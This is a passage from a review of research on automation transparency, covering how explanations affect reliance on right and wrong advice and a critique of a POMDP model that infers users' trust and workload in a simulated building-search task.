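The position of information also affects speed and accuracy. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) pooled 82 effect sizes from 17 studies that compared information laid over the user's view with information on a separate screen. Overlays sped up tasks that required people to combine the two, with no loss of accuracy. For other tasks, separate screens gave better accuracy. Drawing a route on the map may therefore save time, whereas describing it in a side panel would add some. *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (Van de Merwe, 2023) lists poor integration among the limits of transparency,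 along with the risk that useful information gets lost among irrelevant details.

### When time is short

Time pressure could make transparency more helpful, because it can save users work, or less helpful, because they can't read it all. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose a vehicle. The shorter limit raised their workload and made them use the automation less accurately. More transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit. This result doesn't support removing the extra information whenever time is short, or relying on it to make up for time pressure.

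The armour mission shows how to weigh reading time against the time a display saves. Suppose the searcher can judge from the thermal images whether a building holds gunmen, and is right 90% of the time. The 90% is invented, but the other figures come from the experiment. When the robot reports no gunmen, there is still a 30% chance that some are inside, and without the images the best choice is heavy armour, which takes 7 seconds.

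With the images, the searcher wears light armour if the building looks empty and heavy armour if it doesn't. It looks empty 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and that includes the 3% of the time when the searcher has missed the gunmen and loses 20 seconds to an injury. The expected time is

0.66 × 3 + 0.03 × 20 + 0.34 × 7 ≈ 5 seconds

The images save about 2 seconds, so they are worth showing if the searcher can read them in less than that.

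If the robot reports gunmen, the chance of gunmen is 70%. The building then looks empty in the images 34% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), but in about 21% of those cases (0.07 ÷ 0.34) the searcher has missed the gunmen. That is just over the 20% limit for light armour, so the searcher should wear heavy armour whatever the images show, and any time spent on them is wasted. After the other report, the same images are worth 2 seconds, even though the searcher is no better at reading them.

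### What a controller may assume

These findings don't give designers a general figure for the workload that a higher transparency level adds. A higher level can raise workload, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the display and the task. A designer who wants to adapt to workload has to measure the effect of each display on the actual task, alongside the user's other jobs. The test should record decisions and response times as well as ratings, because Stowers and colleagues would have found no added burden from ratings alone.

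The tests also have to measure how long people normally take to respond to each display. Otherwise, a controller that treats slow responses as a sign of high workload can misclassify extra reading time as overload. For example, if the controller adds information and the user takes three seconds longer to read the display, its workload estimate rises and it removes the information. Responses then speed up, the estimate falls, and the controller adds the information again, even though the user's actual workload may not have changed. Comparing each response time with the usual time for the same display avoids this.

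High workload can also make trust harder to estimate. Short cites a 2025 study by Ku and colleagues in which trust predicted reliance less well when workload was high, so a busy user's choices may be weaker evidence of how much they trust the system.

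## When explanations make people accept wrong advice

Explanations take up time, and they can also persuade people to accept wrong advice. Wrong advice can be explained very well, and people who can't easily tell whether advice is right may judge it by the quality of the explanation.

Language models make it especially easy to accept wrong advice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, they imitate experts by using citations, orderly structure and a confident tone, and they produce invented facts as fluently as true ones. Users then assume that a polished answer is reliable. Lawyers once filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up.

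Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (whether people find it coherent) and its usefulness for their goals. The exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Participants rated an argument for the AI's answer helpful for understanding how the AI reached it 83% of the time, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They rated the AI's actual reasoning trace helpful only 56.5% of the time.

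If people respond mainly to plausibility, explanations will make them accept more advice of every kind, right or wrong.

### Why accuracy can still rise

Indiscriminate persuasion can still improve decisions if the system is usually right. Suppose there are two possible answers, so that anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. The advice is right with probability r. An explanation raises acceptance of right advice by a, and acceptance of wrong advice by w. Accuracy then changes by

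r × a − (1 − r) × w

If an explanation raises the acceptance rates for both right and wrong advice by 10 percentage points, accuracy rises by 5 points when the system is right 75% of the time, stays level when it is right half the time, and falls by 5 points when it is right 25% of the time. In all three cases, people are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on used-car prices that comes close to this pattern. The 240 participants had all bought or evaluated used cars before. Each saw 16 listings with photographs and specifications and judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the advice, and the experimenters chose listings on which it was right 75% of the time, as judged by three car experts. Half the participants also read an explanation of the advice.

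Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, as the formula predicts (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9). Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

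Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Compared with people who saw only the overall advice, those who got both the separate assessments and the explanations accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Their accuracy was higher, at 66.9% against 61.8%. The same shifts would have raised accuracy by only about half a point if the AI had been right half the time, and lowered it by about one point if the AI had been right 40% of the time. A participant who ignored the cars and accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, better than any of the groups.

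Showing people the two separate assessments of a car changed what they did only when the assessments agreed. In those cases, people rejected wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5% without the assessments. But the experimenters had made the advice right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no sign that the advice was more likely to be right. Both assessments also came from the same model and could share the same mistake. The trivia teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* likewise took an AI's agreement as confirmation.

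The effect of persuasion depends on how good the user's objections are, as well as on the system's accuracy. Participants in the car experiment rejected the advice 30.5% of the time, and the advice was right in about two-thirds of those cases, so talking them out of some of their objections at random would have helped them. An expert who used the same AI, accepting 95% of its right advice and rejecting 80% of its wrong advice, would be right 91% of the time. If explanations led the expert to drop a random half of these objections, that would fall to 83%.

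### When checking is cheap enough

Researchers reported in many early experiments that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the experiments they reviewed, the AI alone would have done better than the people it helped. In one experiment, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have raised their scores.

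Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 participants judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On every task, people helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

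The same experiments included an early adaptive explanation. When the AI was confident, it explained only its answer, and when it was less confident, it also explained the alternative. It did not take the user's trust into account. The adaptive explanation did not significantly improve accuracy, though there were hints that it moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think harder about the advice, such as making them wait before seeing an explanation. This approach, which they call cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. It also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on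 AI Systems During Decision-Making*, later wrote that people in the experiment also rejected more of the correct advice.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they might gain, and many explanations don't make checking easier. In a reading test, for example, evaluating the AI's explanation can take as much effort as reading the passage. Explanations should help when the task is hard to do alone but the explanation is easy to check.

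They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exits of mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes. On harder ones they reduced it, and more so when they were easier to understand. People also relied less on wrong advice when correct answers paid more. This result is easier to get with mazes, because anyone can check a proposed path by tracing it, whereas a buyer can't check an argument about a car's price that way.

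An explanation can encourage checking by making it faster, and discourage it by making the advice seem more reliable. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose the user loses 60 seconds to a mistake, and a check takes 10 seconds and catches four mistakes out of five. If the user thinks the advice has a 25% chance of being wrong, checking saves 0.25 × 0.8 × 60 = 12 seconds on average, which is more than the 10 seconds it takes. If a fluent explanation lowers the user's estimate to 10%, checking saves less than 5 seconds. The user will then stop checking unless the explanation also cuts the time a check takes by more than half.

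A fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) is consistent with this trade-off. Participants judged claims with the help of an AI's verdicts and could easily open the evidence behind each verdict. They used the evidence less often when they also had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. A poor explanation can therefore prompt a useful check, while a wrong verdict is more dangerous when its explanation seems sound, because the reader has no reason to look further.

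### The convoy experiments

The convoy experiment in which adding the age of a report cancelled the benefit of an agent's reasons is one of a pair. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether seeing an agent's reasoning reduces complacency, measured by how often people accepted its wrong suggestions.

In the first experiment, 60 people each guided three vehicles through a simulated town on three missions of about half an hour, while watching camera feeds for threats. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Messages from a commander told participants whether a reported hazard was real or had cleared, which gave them enough information to catch the mistakes. A third of the participants saw only the suggestions. Another third also saw a short reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and the rest saw the reason and the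 report's age in hours.

| What the agent showed | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Good suggestions rejected (of 12) | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

People who saw only the suggestions accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Giving a reason cut that share by about two-thirds and did not significantly change how often people rejected good suggestions. Unlike the car buyers, these participants became better at telling right advice from wrong, probably because the reason was easy to check. It named a hazard that people could look for in the commander's messages. The explanations in the car experiment described how the AI had reached its advice but, as Mishra and colleagues point out, gave people no further evidence about the car.

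People accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions when the agent gave the age of the report along with its reason as when it gave the reason alone. They also reported significantly more trust in the agent. The group that caught the most mistakes trusted the agent least, which Wright and colleagues attributed to a more critical attitude towards its suggestions.

In the second experiment, with 60 new participants, the map now showed hazards on the proposed alternative route as well as the current one. RoboLeader also gave longer reasons, which included how heavily it had weighted each hazard. On average, people accepted 1.00 wrong suggestion without reasons, 0.90 with reasons and 1.50 with reasons and the age of the reports. None of these differences was significant. Even without reasons, people accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than in the first experiment, so the fuller map may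 have made the agent's reasons less necessary.

But the fuller map did not improve decisions overall. Participants made about 13 correct choices out of 18, compared with 14 to 16 in the first experiment. Since they accepted few wrong suggestions, they must have rejected three or four of the 12 good ones on average. The extra information may have made people more sceptical of all the agent's suggestions, or it may have made the task harder.

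### Arguments for and against

A two-sided explanation gives arguments against the system's answer as well as for it. In the exam-problem experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers with this format than with any other.

Palod and colleagues also report what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 40.9% with two-sided explanations, 43.9% with one-sided ones and 47.3% with the answer alone. The answer alone was therefore worst by this measure, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations increase false trust. People accepted more wrong answers with one-sided explanations than with the answer alone, but their acceptance of right answers rose by more.

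People were equally accurate, at 60.4%, with two-sided explanations and with full reasoning traces. They accepted more right answers with the traces and fewer wrong ones with the two-sided explanations. These effects balanced out because the AI in this experiment was right half the time. If the AI were right 75% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, their accuracy would be about 68% with traces and 64% with two-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

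A pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, which used beer reviews, points to the same trade-off. It highlighted either only the words that supported the AI's answer or the words for and against it. Highlighting both made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but they performed better overall with only the supporting words highlighted.

Two-sided explanations may also suit some users better than others. On problems that participants said they might solve given time, they judged the AI's answer correctly 64.0% of the time with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. On problems they said they could solve immediately, they did worse with two-sided explanations (61.5%) than with the answer alone (80.0%). These comparisons split groups of only 25 people, so they are at most weak evidence that arguments on both sides can confuse someone who already knows the answer.

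A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" and includes only what bears on that choice. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent that picks up its own staff card on the way to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation of that action lists six factors, including that a colleague with better coffee is not in her office. A contrastive explanation of why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's lists only two, that its own card was available and that it preferred to use that one.

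Winikoff tested contrastive and full explanations on descriptions of a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed responses from 104 people. People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with between 3.0 and 3.2 with full ones. Median trust was also higher with no explanation than with a full one, but not significantly. In two of the six scenarios, however, people who saw a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who saw none.

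Explanations don't always persuade. Winikoff suggests that a long or complicated one may reduce trust and confidence. A contrastive explanation can also fail to answer the user's question. One of the pancake explanations compared throwing the pancake with using a spatula, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation in that scenario. The experiment used systems that behaved sensibly, so higher trust was an improvement, and it did not test whether contrastive explanations lead people to accept mistakes.

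### Explaining to a user who distrusts the system

A simple adaptive system might show more explanation whenever it estimates that the user's trust is low. If it estimates trust from how often the user accepts its advice, any explanation that persuades the user to accept more advice will raise the estimate, and the system will record a success even if the additional advice was wrong.

Low trust can also be a sign that the user is paying attention. In the first convoy experiment, people who saw only the agent's reasons trusted it least and caught the most mistakes. Going by the group averages, if a controller had responded to their low trust by also showing them the age of each report, their trust would have risen by 7 points, but they would have accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions.

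Before trying to persuade a user, the controller needs to estimate how likely the advice is to be right when that user is inclined to reject it. For the car buyers that probability was 68%, so persuasion would usually have helped. For the imaginary expert it is only 16%, although the AI is equally accurate overall. The expert would do better with something to check the advice against, or with no explanation. A controller that uses only the AI's average accuracy and the user's level of trust can't distinguish the expert from a car buyer if both reject the advice equally often.

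To learn what each display does, designers also have to measure separately how it affects people's responses to right and wrong advice, which requires many cases of wrong advice. The AI was wrong on 960 decisions in the car experiment, too few to establish whether explanations made people less likely to reject its mistakes. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same experiment would have included only 192 such decisions.

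## A model of how trust and workload respond to the display

To choose a display, a controller must predict how each one will affect the user. For the armour mission, Akash and colleagues made these predictions with a POMDP fitted to the choices and response times of 196 people. The model represents the user by two hidden quantities, trust and workload, and infers both from what the user does at each building.

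### The parts of the model

In the model, trust is either low or high, and so is workload. The system observes neither, but it knows three things that may change them at each building:

- the recommendation, which is light or heavy armour
- the user's last experience, meaning whether the robot's previous recommendation turned out to be right
- the transparency level, which is low for the bare report, medium with the sensor bar, and high with the bar and the thermal images

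These inputs have 12 possible combinations. The system controls only the transparency level, because the recommendation depends on what the sensors find and the last experience depends on whether the sensors were right.

After each recommendation, the system observes whether the user chose the recommended armour (compliance) and how long they took to respond. Emission probabilities give the chance of each observation in each state, such as how often a user with high trust complies. Transition probabilities give the chance that a user moves from one state to another, such as from high trust to low, under each combination of inputs.

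Akash and colleagues assume that trust affects only compliance, that workload affects only response time, and that neither trust nor workload affects the other. They could therefore fit a separate model for each. Each model has 24 transition probabilities, one for each starting state (low or high) under each of the 12 combinations. A joint model would have needed 144 transition probabilities and far more data.

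### The experiment behind the estimates

The data came from 221 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. After six practice buildings, each person completed three missions of 15 buildings each. Each person saw all three displays, one per mission, in random order. The robot's mistakes were equally likely to be false alarms or missed gunmen.

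Nobody supervised the participants, so the experimenters removed the 25 who took longer than about 40 seconds on any choice, assuming they were not paying attention. That left 588 missions and 8,820 choices.

These choices do not divide evenly among the 12 combinations. The robot was wrong only 30% of the time, so for each pairing of display and recommendation, only about 400 choices came after a wrong recommendation. The separate estimates for users with low trust and users with high trust must both come from those 400. If a quarter of them came from users with low trust, the estimate for that group would use about 100 choices.

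### Fitting the model

Fitting the model means finding the probabilities that would make the recorded behaviour most likely. For trust, Akash and colleagues used a version of the Baum–Welch algorithm. It starts with guessed probabilities, calculates how likely each user was to be in each state at every building, re-estimates the probabilities from the results, and repeats. This method did not suit response times, which vary continuously and don't follow a bell curve, so for workload they used a genetic algorithm. It tries many candidate settings, discards those that fit badly and recombines the rest.

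A fitting method can get stuck on settings that are better than any similar ones but not the best overall. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) describes a later model from the same university, fitted with a genetic algorithm because earlier work suggested that Baum–Welch is more prone to this problem and more sensitive to the initial guess. Repeating the fitting from random starting points gave probabilities that agreed to at least four significant figures.

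The fitting finds two patterns of behaviour, which the researchers then name. In the armour model, the researchers call the state in which people usually agree with the robot "high trust" and the state in which people usually respond slowly "high workload". The fitting used no ratings of trust or workload.

### The estimates

| Estimate | Low state | High state |
|---|---|---|
| Trust at the start of a mission | 12.86% | 87.14% |
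| Chance of agreeing, given the trust state | 0.29% | 97.87% |
| Workload at the start of a mission | 30.97% | 69.03% |
| Mean response time, given the workload state | 0.70 s | 2.97 s |

Most people started with high trust. Akash and colleagues say this fits earlier findings that people tend to trust automation they have not yet used, and they attribute the high initial workload to people getting used to the interface.

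The starting values may not carry over to other settings. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar model to data from people working with simulated hospital robots and estimated a 94% chance that trust was low at the start. They suggest that the participants' age and the failures they saw during practice may explain the low starting trust.

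The response times follow an ex-Gaussian distribution, which is the distribution of the sum of a bell-curve part and an exponential part. It rises steeply and has a long tail of slow responses. A response faster than about 1.19 seconds is more likely under low workload, and a slower one is more likely under high workload. The two distributions overlap, however. Under the published parameters, about 19% of responses under high workload are faster than 1.19 seconds, and about 15% under low workload are slower.

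### How the displays affected trust

The thermal images in the high-transparency display could raise or lower trust, while the bare report in the low-transparency display tended to leave it unchanged. Except when the robot recommended heavy armour just after being wrong, high transparency was the most likely to move a user from high trust to low, and low transparency was the least likely to move a user from low trust to high.

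Akash and colleagues attribute the drop in trust to better calibration, since the images let people avoid following a faulty recommendation, but the same pattern could appear without any change in trust. Suppose a searcher's opinion of the robot never changes, but they can always tell from the images whether gunmen are inside. They will agree with the robot when it is right, 70% of the time, and disagree the other 30%. At every building, the model would then estimate a 30% chance of moving from high trust to low and a 70% chance of moving from low to high. With the bare report, the searcher has only their general opinion of the robot to go on, so their choices should be more consistent.

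The recommendation also affected the trust estimates. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the probabilities of moving to high trust were above 91%, well over the robot's 70% accuracy. Akash and colleagues call this over-trust and attribute it to caution, because wearing heavy armour unnecessarily wastes only 4 seconds. Caution alone could produce the result, because a searcher who always wears heavy armour would seem to trust the robot when it recommends heavy armour and distrust it when it recommends light armour.

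### How the displays affected workload

More transparency usually made users with low workload more likely to move to high workload. Users who already had high workload were most likely to stay there with high transparency, but they were also more likely to stay there with the bare report than with the sensor bar. Akash and colleagues suggest that the bare report may have left these users confused, without enough information to decide.

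Recommending light armour was also more likely to lead to high workload than recommending heavy armour. People have reason to hesitate when a mistake could lose them 20 seconds.

An earlier version of the model gave simpler results. Akash, Polson and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback*, found that high transparency was always likely to increase workload. It also tended to raise trust when trust was low and reduce it when trust was high, much as in the later experiment.

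The companion paper by Akash, Reid and Jain (2019) describes the earlier experiment, which had 79 participants, 14 buildings per mission and a robot that was right 80% of the time. Searching a building took 15 seconds with protective gear and 5 seconds without, and an injury added two minutes. The 2019 model sorted response times into fast, medium and slow, whereas the 2020 model used the times themselves. The 2020 experiment also had a redesigned interface. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear why the workload result differed.

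In the earlier mission, too, caution could look like distrust. Going without the gear saved 10 seconds but risked losing 120, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of danger was below one in twelve. When the robot reported no danger, the chance of danger was still one in five. A user who knew the robot's reliability and had no other evidence should therefore have worn the gear every time.

### Updating the belief

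The system updates its belief about the user in two steps. It first uses the transition probabilities to predict the user's current state from the previous belief and the new inputs. It then revises the prediction according to what the user does:

new probability of a state = (probability of the observation in that state × predicted probability of the state) ÷ (sum of the same product over all states)

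Suppose a user disagrees with the robot. To keep the example simple, leave out the transition step and use the initial probabilities as the prediction:

- for low trust, 0.9971 × 0.1286 ≈ 0.128
- for high trust, 0.0213 × 0.8714 ≈ 0.019

A single disagreement has raised the probability of low trust from 0.13 to 0.128 ÷ (0.128 + 0.019), or about 0.87. If the user had agreed instead, it would have fallen to about 0.0004.

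The estimated trust state is nearly a record of the user's last choice. A disagreement multiplies the odds of low trust by about 47 (0.9971 ÷ 0.0213), which makes low trust the more likely state unless the estimated probability of high trust was already at least 98%. An agreement is even stronger evidence, multiplying the odds of high trust by more than 300. The transition step normally allows some chance that trust has changed since the last building, which helps keep the estimate from becoming too certain for a new choice to reverse.

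A model that uses only the last choice, the last outcome, the new recommendation and the display may still predict fairly well whether the user will agree. But it can't represent an attitude that builds up over a whole mission. It will treat someone who followed the robot's advice at ten buildings and rejected it at the eleventh much like someone who has rejected it every time.

The user's last choice may affect the model's predictions only briefly. When the robot recommends heavy armour, the model predicts high trust with a probability above 91%, even for a user who has just disagreed.

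Updating the workload estimate works the same way, except that the strength of the evidence varies with response time. Leaving out transitions again, the probability of high workload starts at 0.69. A response time of 0.7 seconds lowers it to about 0.34, while 2 seconds raises it to 0.91 and 3 seconds to 0.99.

### Whether agreement measures trust

The hospital model of Mangalindan and colleagues treats low trust differently. While counting medicines, participants chose whether to let a robot make each delivery by itself or to steer it by remote control. Data from 16 people, each making 60 such choices, gave these estimates:

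| Delivery | Let the robot deliver, low trust | Let the robot deliver, high trust |
|---|---|---|
| To one room | 51% | 100% |
| To several rooms | 46% | 91% |

In the armour model, people with low trust almost always reject the robot's advice, but in the hospital model they rely on the robot about half the time. Seeing a user let the robot deliver therefore only about doubles the estimated odds that their trust is high, and the system needs to observe several choices to make a reliable estimate. Steering the robot by hand is stronger evidence of low trust, because people with high trust rarely do it.

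Mangalindan and colleagues also compared their estimates with trust ratings from 1 to 10 that participants gave after each delivery. When they averaged both over three deliveries, the median estimate rose with the rating. This supports their reading of the hidden state as trust, although the comparison covered only 15 people and used medians, which hide the size of the errors for individuals. It also treats the probability of high trust as if it measured the amount of trust. A probability of 50% means that low and high trust are equally likely given the system's data, even though the user may be quite sure which it is.

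The scoring could also explain why people steered by hand. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, while manual delivery always earned 30. Because the robot succeeded 75% of the time, letting it deliver earned an average of 12.5 points, so even someone who trusted the robot to exactly the right degree would have scored more by steering it.

Williams and colleagues tested inferred trust on a larger group of 340 people, who guided a penguin around obstacles on a screen and decided before each round whether to switch on an automatic assistant. The model estimated trust and self-confidence from people's choices and their ratings of their own confidence. The researchers then checked the trust estimates against trust ratings they had not used to fit the model.

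The model's trust estimates matched participants' reports moderately well. Given one moment when a participant reported high trust and another when a participant reported low trust, the model would rank them correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used the same people whose data had trained the model, so the figure may be lower for new users.

Using the assistant indicated trust only among people who were confident in their own ability. In that group, those with high trust used the assistant 89% of the time and those with low trust 10%. Among people with low self-confidence, the figures were 50% and 51%. The armour model has no state for self-confidence. If the same pattern holds for its users, the model will classify someone as trusting the robot when they follow it because they doubt their own reading of the thermal images.

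### Whether response time measures workload

Akash and colleagues justify using response time by citing studies in which people reacted more slowly as their workload rose. Some of these studies used the peripheral detection task, in which a driver responds to a signal at the edge of their view while driving. That task is secondary to driving, whereas response time in the armour mission is the time taken to make the main decision, including thinking about the evidence.

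The model also does not account for how long each display usually takes to read, so it can only treat extra viewing time as high workload. The two workload states differ by about 2.3 seconds on average, and some of the apparent effect of high transparency on workload may be the time people spend looking at the images.

Fast responses are also ambiguous. A person who answers in 0.7 seconds may find the choice easy, or may have stopped reading the display. The experimenters removed people who took too long but describe no similar rule for people who answered too quickly.

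Modelling trust and workload separately also discards information. Someone who agrees immediately and someone who agrees after ten seconds of doubt get the same trust estimate, because response time affects only the workload estimate. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that the two states may affect each other, and Akash later analysed how they interact in *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*.

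### One model for everyone

Akash and colleagues fitted a single model to all 196 people, on the assumption that it could represent the general population. Research on changes in trust suggests that people differ more than a single model allows. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes three patterns. "Bayesian decision makers" adjust their trust to the robot's performance, and their trust gradually settles. "Oscillators" swing widely between high and low trust, and "disbelievers" have very little trust in the robot throughout.

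*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorted 130 people into these groups and found 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. All three patterns appeared at every level of reliability tested, so they were not just responses to a particularly good or bad machine. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), Bhat, Lyons and colleagues found that disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others, and expected less of the robot.

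A shared model averages over these differences. Suppose half the users with low trust regain trust as soon as the robot is right, and the other half never do. The fitted model will give everyone a 50% chance of recovering, which is wrong for both groups. More observations of the same user won't correct this, because the system updates only its belief about the user's current state and keeps the transition probabilities fixed.

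Fitting a separate model to each person would require a lot of data from every new user. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) instead grouped people whose trust changed in similar ways and fitted a model to each group, using data from 51 people who supervised a simulated search for survivors. A system would then only have to work out which group a new user belongs to.

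Their model also replaces low and high trust with a scale from 0 to 100%. In the middle of the scale, it calculates the next level of trust as

next trust = a × current trust + b × performance + c

It uses one set of values for a, b and c when the system performs well and another when it performs badly, so trust can fall quickly and recover slowly. A two-state model can also make losing trust more likely than regaining it, but it can't represent a small loss. Adding more states would help, but with three levels of trust the armour model would need 72 transition probabilities for trust alone, up from 24.

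### Learning from displays that never changed

The model is meant to predict what happens when the system changes the display, but participants saw only one display throughout each mission. The estimated effect of the thermal images therefore comes almost entirely from people who had also seen thermal images at the previous building. Someone who first gets them after ten reports without them may need longer to read them, or may wonder why the robot is suddenly showing more. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their controller sometimes switched displays rapidly from one building to the next, and that the model does not include the effect of this switching on the user.

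## Choosing the level of transparency and testing the choice

The designer of a controller has to predict how people will respond to each display and decide which responses are desirable. For the armour mission, Akash and colleagues wanted people to make quick, correct decisions whether or not the robot was right. They measured both speed and correctness in seconds, combined them into a single reward, and calculated which display should produce the highest reward for each estimate of the user's trust and workload.

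### The reward

The decision reward is the time that a choice of armour costs, written as a negative number:

| | Light armour | Heavy armour |
|---|---|---|
| No gunmen in the building | −3 | −7 |
| Gunmen in the building | −23 | −7 |

In this table, rejecting bad advice scores as well as following good advice. There is no reward for trust itself, although the driving version of the controller does reward calibrated trust.

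The response-time reward is minus the number of seconds the user takes to choose. In the model, response time depends only on workload, so this reward averages about −0.7 when workload is low and −3.0 when it is high.

A weight ζ (zeta), between 0 and 1, mixes the two:

reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

Akash and colleagues built controllers with ζ set to 0.50, 0.91 and 0.95. At 0.50, a second spent searching or recovering counts the same as a second spent deciding. At 0.91 it counts about ten times as much, and at 0.95 nineteen times as much. The participants' goal was to search all the buildings as fast as possible, which corresponds to ζ = 0.50. A higher ζ makes sense if an injury is worse than the 20-second delay it causes.

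Rewards at later buildings count for less. Akash and colleagues set the discount from the number of buildings in a mission, N = 15:

discount = N ÷ (N + 1) = 0.9375

Each building counts 0.9375 times as much as the one before, so the fifteenth has a weight of roughly 1/e, or 37%. The calculation covers an endless series of buildings, so at the end of a mission the controller still gives up some immediate reward to leave the user in a better state for later buildings, even though none remain.

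### What good choices are worth

When the robot recommends light armour, obeying costs 9 seconds on average and refusing costs 7, as the earlier arithmetic showed. When it recommends heavy armour, obeying always costs 7 seconds. Refusing means wearing light armour into a building that has a 70% chance of holding gunmen, which costs 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17 seconds. The robot makes each recommendation half the time, so the average costs per building are:

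| What the person does | Robot recommends light | Robot recommends heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 7 s | 17 s | 12 s |
| Always obeys | 9 s | 7 s | 8 s |
| Always wears heavy armour | 7 s | 7 s | 7 s |
| Obeys only when the robot is right | 4.2 s | 5.8 s | 5 s |

Over 15 buildings, always obeying costs 120 seconds, always wearing heavy armour 105, and perfect discrimination 75.

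Changing how much a person trusts the recommendations can't cut their time per building from 7 seconds to 5. Saving those two seconds requires telling right recommendations from wrong ones. A display that helps people do this can save a cautious person up to 2 seconds per building and an obedient person up to 3, minus the time it takes to read.

### What the reward formula leaves out

A POMDP attaches rewards to the user's states, so Akash and colleagues had to convert the cost of each choice of armour into a cost for each trust state. They took the chance that a user in that state agrees with the robot, multiplied it by the average cost of agreeing, and added the same product for disagreeing. With their estimates, the formula gives these costs:

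| Robot recommends | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 7.0 s | 9.0 s |
| Heavy armour | 17.0 s | 7.2 s |

According to these figures, the best user wears heavy armour everywhere, trusting every recommendation of heavy armour and distrusting every recommendation of light armour. Even if a controller could set trust at will, the expected average would be about 7.1 seconds per building. No controller in this model could achieve the 5 seconds of a person who can tell good advice from bad.

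The formula uses the same chance of agreement whether the recommendation is right or wrong, which implies that the person can't tell the difference. Akash and colleagues stated this assumption in the proof behind their 2019 controller, where the true situation is independent of what the human infers. Once the recommendation is known, this fairly describes someone with only the bare report, but it is wrong for someone looking at thermal images of the gunmen.

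Suppose a searcher reads the images perfectly and so disagrees with the robot exactly when it is wrong, 30% of the time. The formula treats disagreement as equally likely whether the recommendation is right or wrong. It therefore gives the searcher an average time of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 7 = 8.4 seconds when the robot recommends light armour, and 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 17 = 10 seconds when it recommends heavy. The overall average is 9.2 seconds, but the searcher's real average is 5. A searcher who always obeys the bare report averages 8 seconds, both by the formula and in fact. The formula would therefore rank the bare report 1.2 seconds ahead of the images, when the images are really 3 seconds better before reading time is counted.

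The response-time reward adds to this bias because it penalizes the time users spend looking at the images, while the decision reward does not count most of the benefit of that time.

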